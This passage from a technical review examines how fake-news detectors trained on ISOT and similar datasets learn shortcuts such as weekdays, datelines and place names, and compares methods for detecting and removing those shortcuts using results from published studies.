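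In a neural network, even the score may hardly change. In the earlier two-word example, deleting "Wednesday" lowered the probability by 5 points when "Washington" was still there, but would lower it by 30 points without "Washington". A test that removes only one kind of word at a time could therefore find almost no effect, even though the words together matter a great deal.

Researchers can reduce this problem by deleting weekdays, cities and datelines separately and then in every combination. They can also repeat the test on articles that have few other signs of agency style or that the detector finds hard to classify. If removing all date and place information still has no more effect than the neutral edits, the detector probably depends little on it for those articles. A different detector trained on the same corpus needs its own test.

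A positive result shows that a word influences the verdict, but not that the word explains the detector's high score on the benchmark. Weekdays could change a few borderline verdicts while most of the score came from other features of the agency's style.

### Sparse autoencoders

The counterfactual test requires someone to suspect first that weekdays or cities are shortcuts. Sparse autoencoders might help people find candidates inside a transformer. Each number in a transformer's vector for a word piece usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the vector from a few active units out of a large set. Ideally, each unit, or feature, corresponds to one idea that a person can recognise.

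Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science. The transformer represented each word piece with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at once. Some features responded to sports statistics, others to hostages or Nintendo consoles. Kerrigan and colleagues ranked the features by the labels and errors of the articles that activated them, to help users find the interesting ones.

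In a fake-news detector, such a feature might respond to all weekdays, or to cities at the start of a report, which would be an advantage over explanations that score each word separately. But Kerrigan and colleagues did not test a fake-news detector, and no published study seems to apply sparse autoencoders to one.

The ranking would also be less helpful on ISOT, because almost every feature typical of Reuters prose would correlate with the verdict "real", whether or not the detector used it. Kerrigan and colleagues say that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A weekday feature in the ranking would therefore be a reason to run the counterfactual test, but couldn't replace it. The five doctoral students who tried the tool generally found it useful, though some complained that many features were hard to interpret.

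### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they require and in how they fail.

| Method | Access needed | What it finds | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-test for each word | Texts and labels | Words tied to a label | Genuine clues, weak links in common words, duplicated stories | Rare words, phrases and word order |
| Human judgement, with matched sentences | Texts, labels and annotators | Which tied words are spurious | Genuine words with few good matches | Words whose matches come from another publisher |
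| Weights of a linear classifier | The trained classifier | Words with a large influence when present | Large weights on words that seldom occur | Cues spread over many words, and anything only a transformer uses |
| Single-word inputs | The detector's scores | Labels the detector links with a word by itself | Reactions to unnatural input | Cues that work only in context |
| LIME and SHAP | The detector's scores for many altered copies | Words that influence one verdict | Noise from too few copies | Overlapping cues, and rare cues in averages over all articles |
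| Integrated gradients | The inside of the model | Words that influence one verdict | Words that matter only with a badly chosen baseline | Cues made of several words |
| Sparse autoencoder | The inside of the model and many texts | Groups of related words that go with a verdict | Features that go with a verdict but don't cause it | Ideas that the autoencoder does not separate |
| Counterfactual edits | The detector's verdicts, preferably also its scores | The effect of a suspected word on the output | Edits that change facts or sound unnatural | Cues nobody suspects, and cues that others can replace |

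## How to remove the shortcut, and what removal achieves

A developer who finds that a detector relies on weekdays or city names can delete those words, train the detector differently, collect different articles, or give the detector evidence to check a story against. Deleting words is the easiest. Checking stories against evidence is closest to what a fact-checker does, but evidence-based detectors also rely on shortcuts.

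### Deleting the words

Verma's cleaning program removes datelines and the word "Reuters" from both real and fake articles. Removing "Reuters" only from the real articles would create a new cue, because the flagged websites sometimes cite Reuters as a source and the word would then appear only in fake articles.

Verma argues that treating both classes alike introduces no new asymmetry. The rule itself is symmetric, but it changes about 99% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, so any trace it leaves, such as a stray dash, would mark an article as real. Deleting weekdays carries the same risk. "The Senate voted on Wednesday to extend the limit" becomes "The Senate voted on to extend the limit", and a transformer could learn that a dangling "on" indicates agency prose. Deleting the whole phrase "on Wednesday" avoids this.

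Deleting words stops a forger from exploiting them. If a TF-IDF classifier has no weekdays in its vocabulary, adding "Wednesday" to a story cannot directly change its score. With a transformer, the weekdays must be deleted from the stories it classifies as well as from the training data, because it has vectors for them from pretraining. But the forger can still imitate the rest of the agency's style, which was enough for a classifier to reach an F1 of 0.926 after Verma deleted a thousand words.

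### What a placeholder still reveals

Many researchers replace a word with a placeholder, so that "on Wednesday" becomes "on DATE". This keeps the sentence grammatical and hides which day it was, but it still shows that the writer named a day.

A placeholder can make the shortcut easier to learn when the cue comes from house style. Suppose each of five weekdays occurs in 12% of real articles and 4% of fake ones, and no article names more than one. If one placeholder replaces all five, it occurs in 60% of real articles and 20% of fake ones. The ratio is still 3 to 1, but the classifier now has to learn only one weight, from five times as many examples.

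Placeholders work better when the cue is a particular value. If "2016" is typical of fake articles and "2018" of real ones, replacing both with "YEAR" removes the difference. The same applies to "Ferguson" and "Ottawa" in a collection of breaking-news tweets.

### Masking names in four datasets

*Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) compared deletion with several kinds of placeholder. It used four collections from different periods: headlines from fact-checking sites (MultiFC, 2007–2015), articles on the 2016 US election (Horne17), celebrity news (Celebrity, 2016–2017) and posts about Covid-19 (Constraint, 2020). Many of the word pairs most closely tied to a label were people's names, but some were places, such as "rhode island" and "new jersey", which were among the ten pairs most typical of real headlines in MultiFC.

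Software first tagged the named entities (names of people, places, organisations and the like). One method deleted them all, and another replaced each with its type, such as PER for a person or LOC for a location. A third replaced only people's names, using the office or occupation each person held at the time, as listed in the public database Wikidata. "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 both became "President of the United States". A fourth method did the same and deleted the other names, while a fifth replaced those other names with their types.

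Murayama and colleagues trained BERT on each version. The table shows averages of their accuracy figures, in per cent, with equal weight for each pair of training and test sets. For the last column, they trained on MultiFC headlines from 2012–2015 and tested on headlines from 2016–2018.

| Treatment of names | Same dataset | Other datasets | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.7 | 56.7 | 63.9 |
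| All deleted | 76.8 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| All replaced by type | 77.4 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| People replaced by office | 77.4 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| People replaced by office, others deleted | 75.6 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
| People replaced by office, others replaced by type | 74.7 | 57.5 | 64.4 |

Every method slightly lowered accuracy on the same dataset and raised it somewhat on the others. Deletion did better than replacement by type on other datasets and in later years, as expected if placeholders preserve part of the cue.

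The results behind these averages varied widely. Two of the twelve tests on other datasets, both on the Covid-19 posts, accounted for about two thirds of the total gain from deleting all names. In one of them, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 76.3%. The Horne17 test set had only about 50 articles, so one article changed the result by about two points.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of masking places. Replacing only people's names left every city name in the text, yet it worked about as well on other datasets as also deleting places and organisations. In later years, deleting the other names added 0.7 points, or about 17 of 2,389 headlines. The effect of masking dates is even less clear, because Murayama and colleagues do not say whether their software tagged them.

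Wikidata can also supply a misleading replacement. In one post that called Narendra Modi "PM", masking replaced his name with "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had held earlier.

### Removing opinion articles

Another way to clean a dataset is to remove whole articles. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei, in *Transforming Fake News*, argue that opinion pieces are neither real nor fake and that leaving them in teaches a detector misleading patterns. They trained a classifier to recognise opinion and removed the articles it flagged from the training data. They used ISOT and the Combined Corpus, which has nearly 80,000 articles on more varied topics. The table gives the accuracy of the transformer DeBERTa.

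| Trained on | Tested on | All articles | Opinion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | ISOT | 99.7% | Not reported |
| ISOT | Combined Corpus | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Combined Corpus | Combined Corpus | 98.8% | Not reported |
| Combined Corpus | ISOT | 73.0% | 80.8% |

The filter helped DeBERTa when it trained on the more varied collection and hurt it slightly when it trained on ISOT. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei think too few ISOT articles remained after filtering. The filter was also crude, since the opinion classifier was 78% accurate on a dataset of 50 articles.

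The paper gives two different accuracies without the filter, 77.5% and 68.1%, for DistilBERT trained on the Combined Corpus and tested on ISOT. With the filter, accuracy was 71.4%, so the filter either helped or hurt depending on which of the first two figures is right.

The filter does not target dates or places. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei describe removing web addresses, punctuation and stop words, but not datelines or the agency's name. Their cleaning would turn "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" into "WASHINGTON Reuters", which is just as useful to a classifier. The 99.7% score on ISOT may therefore depend on that tag.

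### Giving names their own branch

Deleting names also removes information. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, proposed ENDEF, a training method that keeps names in the text but tries to stop the detector from learning what each name suggests about the label. They designed it because these links change over time, as in this collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

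| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 | Items, 2010–2017 | Items, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 51% | 32% | 543 | 197 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | 212 | 59 |
| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | 158 | 51 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | 29 | 144 |
| All items | 25% | 20% | 10,221 | 6,128 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the example of Trump. Of the items naming him, 97% were real in 2010–2017, but only 33% were in 2018. The 97% figure comes from just 29 items, so the city names, which occur more often, are better evidence. The share of fakes among items naming Nanjing fell from nearly three times the average to less than half of it.

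ENDEF trains two networks together. The detector reads the whole text and gives a score r_P. A second network receives only the names and gives a score r_E. During training, the method combines them:

ŷ = σ(α r_P + (1 − α) r_E)

Here ŷ is the predicted probability that an item is fake, σ converts a score into a probability, and α sets the detector's weight. Zhu and colleagues found that α = 0.8 worked best. The training loss is the error of ŷ plus 0.2 times the error of the names-only network. To classify a new item, ENDEF drops the names-only score r_E and uses σ(r_P) alone. The names-only network is meant to account for the names during training, so that the detector learns to rely on them less.

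The formula achieves less than this suggests. Let e be the log-odds of fake given only the names, and s the amount that the rest of the text adds. The loss is lowest when r_E equals e and the weighted sum equals e + s. Solving for the detector's score gives:

r_P = e + s/α

With α = 0.8, this is e + 1.25s. A perfectly trained detector would still count the names in full and count the rest of the text only 25% more heavily. If an otherwise neutral item named Nanjing, e would be about 0.8, and the detector would still give the item a 69% probability of being fake. Real networks rarely reach this minimum, so ENDEF may remove more of the bias in practice, but the loss function doesn't guarantee it. A weekday that the software did not tag as a name would belong to s, so it could gain weight.

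Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. Macro F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the Weibo data and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop, the entertainment part of FakeNewsNet. They suggest that names matter less in GossipCop because its items are about five times as long as those from Weibo.

Zhu and colleagues also tested ENDEF on ten months of data from their own detection system in 2021, which had about 40 real items for every fake one. Macro F1 improved by 0.6% to 2.6% over the original detectors, and they put the best version into use. The gains are small but fairly consistent. However, ENDEF training also deletes or masks random words and names. They did not test this step separately, so it may account for some of the improvement.

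### Training for stable predictions

For each text, virtual adversarial training finds the small change to the word vectors that would alter the prediction most, then trains the network to keep its prediction steady under that change. It does not target any particular kind of word. It also requires no labels, so Kishi and colleagues could add articles from the 2019 edition of NELA without their publisher ratings.

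On the collection it was trained on, BERT's macro F1 rose by an average of 0.7 points. On other collections, it fell by an average of about 1.4 points. Most of that fall came from training on a Kaggle collection and testing on ISOT, where F1 dropped from 0.816 to 0.616. The other changes ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8.

Predictions can become more stable without being based on better evidence. If a detector has learned that weekdays indicate real news, this method can teach it to apply that rule more consistently. Kishi and colleagues similarly suggest that the method can spread biases from the labelled data to the unlabelled articles.

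### Rewriting every text

Wan and colleagues injected cues such as tone and sentiment into news and also tried to remove them. Their method, SMF, uses a language model to paraphrase, summarise or neutrally rewrite every text before the detector trains on it or classifies it. The table gives DeBERTa's average accuracy (%) over 16 datasets in the test where the link between cue and label is reversed.

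| Injected cue | No SMF | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

Wan and his co-authors report improvements of up to 838%. That figure is for another detector, DISC, whose accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9%, and it is so large because DISC started far below chance. Rewriting weakened the false link but did not restore normal performance. For the first four cues, DeBERTa's accuracy with SMF ranged from 21% to 57%, compared with 80.2% without an injected cue.

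Combining neutral rewriting with summaries worked better than neutral rewriting alone on AntiVax, a collection of tweets about vaccines. With an injected sentiment cue, adding the summaries raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 44.8% to 69.2%.

In the rows for age and gender, where there is little to remove, DeBERTa lost between 1 and 5 points with SMF. Wan and colleagues suspect that rewriting sometimes changes whether a text is true.

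They did not test dates or places. A faithful paraphrase of the Senate report would probably keep "Wednesday", because the day is part of the claim. With a more specific instruction, the model could write all dates in the same form. Given the publication date, it could change both "today" and "on Wednesday" to "on March 15". This would remove a difference in house style without hiding when the event took place, although articles that name no day would still stand out.

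### Matching true and false articles

If a dataset's true and false stories come from the same outlets and weeks and cover the same events, datelines and weekdays should be about equally common in both classes. In Verma's terms, this matching lowers I(s; y), the information that an article's provenance gives about its label. The classifier then gains little from learning agency style.

Researchers have matched real and fake articles on single features, such as month in Ahmed's early data and topic in one of Torabi Asr and Taboada's test sets. A classifier could still use the unmatched features as shortcuts, such as the publisher in Ahmed's data.

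Matching by outlet is harder because reliable publishers print few false stories. In the earlier invented example, 1% of an agency's articles were false, so a researcher would have to check about 10,000 articles to find 100 false ones. Those 100 would mostly be honest mistakes, which may differ from deliberate fabrications. Disreputable websites are easier to start with because they also publish accurate stories, but someone still has to check each article.

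*SoK* got around this by editing true Reuters articles to make them false. That method works for a test, as its 100 articles showed, but in training data the edits could become a new shortcut. If the editors often made stories false by adding "not", a classifier could learn to flag negations.

*Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* applies matching to words instead of building a matched dataset. For each word, a model estimates a propensity score, which is the probability that an article contains the word given the rest of its text. The method then pairs each article that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar score, and compares their labels. It ranks words by how strongly they are still associated with a label after matching, and the classifier uses only the top-ranked ones.

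In ISOT, a Reuters report that mentions Wednesday would probably be paired with a Reuters report that doesn't. Both are labelled real, so "wednesday" should drop in the ranking.

The experiment used the two parts of FakeNewsNet, which had 864 political articles and 10,646 entertainment articles after the classes were balanced. The researchers trained a logistic regression on each part and tested it on the other. Matching raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.68 in one direction and from 0.63 to 0.67 in the other. It also changed the top words for the political articles from "trump", "obama", "senator", "donald" and "action" to "makes", "leaves", "confirmed", "nightmare" and "inside".

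The comparison favors the method because the baseline chose the words that occur in the most articles and ignored the labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing words that predict the label. A better baseline would rank words by their association with the label, but without matching. The method can also correct only for differences that are detectable in the text. The real entertainment stories all come from one website, E! Online, so among entertainment stories the label is tied to a publisher, as in ISOT.

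### Using more publishers

Mixing many publishers in each class takes less work than matching articles. Kishi and colleagues added more than 400,000 articles from the 2019 edition of NELA to each of their three smaller collections, this time with the publisher-level labels. BERT's macro F1 rose by 27.0 points on average on the other collections and fell by 0.7 points on the collection it was trained on.

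Almost all of this gain came from NELA. Training on the combined sets gave an average F1 of 0.733 on other collections, and training on NELA alone gave 0.744. A detector that has to recognise many reliable publishers cannot depend on the habits of one agency, which may explain why it does better on other collections.

The labels still apply to publishers rather than individual stories, so the detector may have learned to recognise the styles of reliable publishers instead of true stories. NELA-trained BERT scored 0.961 on ISOT but only 0.600 on FakeNewsNet. NELA's reliable sources may include Reuters or newspapers that reprint its reports, so weekdays and datelines could again help the detector on ISOT.

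### Checking claims against evidence

An evidence-based detector compares a claim with other sources. Commonly, the program enters the claim into a search engine and gives a classifier both the claim and the short extracts from the top ten results. The classifier can then use the extracts to check, for example, whether the Senate voted. But it could also learn only which kinds of search results go with false claims.

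Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) tested for this in *Automatic Fake News Detection* by withholding part of the input. They used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes. When they collected search results for a claim, they excluded the fact-checking site the claim came from. The table gives BERT's macro F1 on each set.

| Input | PolitiFact | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.282 | 0.312 |
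| Evidence only | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Claim and evidence | 0.292 | 0.313 |

BERT performed best when it was given only the search results, without the claim. The search results must therefore contain signs of the label, perhaps because false claims bring up pages that debunk them. Hansen and colleagues point out that "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same evidence. If they did, a detector that uses only the evidence would have to give both claims the same verdict.

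When BERT received both the claim and the evidence extracts, removing the extracts one by one barely lowered its score. Adding evidence therefore does not seem to have stopped the model from relying mainly on the claim's wording.

In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022) tried to make BERT use both the claim and the evidence, either by removing signs of style and emotion or by giving the model separate scores for emotional words. The table shows the macro F1 with both inputs and its difference from the score with evidence alone.

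| Preparation | Snopes, both inputs | Gain over evidence alone | PolitiFact, both inputs | Gain over evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.295 | −0.003 | 0.282 | −0.038 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adjectives kept | 0.340 | +0.046 | 0.285 | −0.022 |
| Stop words removed | 0.304 | +0.043 | 0.303 | −0.023 |
| Both of these steps | 0.312 | +0.012 | 0.290 | −0.003 |
| Emotion scores added | 0.344 | +0.038 | 0.318 | −0.015 |

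Several of these steps made the claim useful on Snopes, but none did on PolitiFact. A positive gain from adding the claim can still be misleading. Removing stop words raised the Snopes score with both inputs by only 0.009, and most of the apparent gain came from a 0.037 drop in the evidence-only score. Keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives produced a more genuine improvement, but it leaves weekdays and city names in the text because they are nouns.

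All of these scores are low. Kelk and colleagues say they merged the grades into true, mixture and false. Random guessing among three labels would score about 0.28 with the mix of labels that Hansen and colleagues report for Snopes.

Newer systems use large language models, which bring knowledge from their training. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without any evidence. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and judged the rest from what it had learned in training. In a second experiment, the model first wrote documents that supported a claim, opposed it or were neutral, and the system used these to search for evidence. About half of the evidence it found was unique to each version, yet the final verdicts stayed largely the same.

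That stability could mean that the different pieces of evidence agreed, or that the model gave them little weight. Testing the model with evidence that contradicts the original would help to show which. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also found that language models can judge many claims from memory, but that their accuracy depends on how the evidence is presented, so the models do not simply ignore it.

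Evidence may also be unavailable when a claim needs checking. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) notes that breaking news often has few reliable sources, and that most fact-checking systems then call a claim unverifiable. *Verify as You Go* (2026) reports that older detectors typically search a fixed collection of evidence that does not keep up with events. Falling back on a classifier that judges only wording would bring back the original shortcuts when there is little evidence to check its verdicts against.

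### When to keep dates and places

The case for masking is strongest when a detector has only the article's text. It usually can't check whether the Senate voted on Wednesday, so the weekday mostly reflects the writer's style. Masking the weekday loses little information and stops forgers from exploiting it. A language model might be an exception, because it might detect that a date and a weekday don't match, or have learned when a well-known event took place.

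A detector that checks claims against evidence needs the names and dates that placeholders replace. Wan and colleagues give "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" as an example of factual misinformation. With placeholders, it becomes "The capital of LOC is LOC", which nobody can check. "The Senate voted on DATE" could match a report about a different vote. The original date also helps a system choose sources from the right period.

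A single detector can use the full text to search for evidence and compare sources, while any part that judges the writing receives a version without weekdays and datelines. Developers would still have to check that the comparison depends on both the claim and the evidence, for instance by pairing a claim with another claim's evidence.
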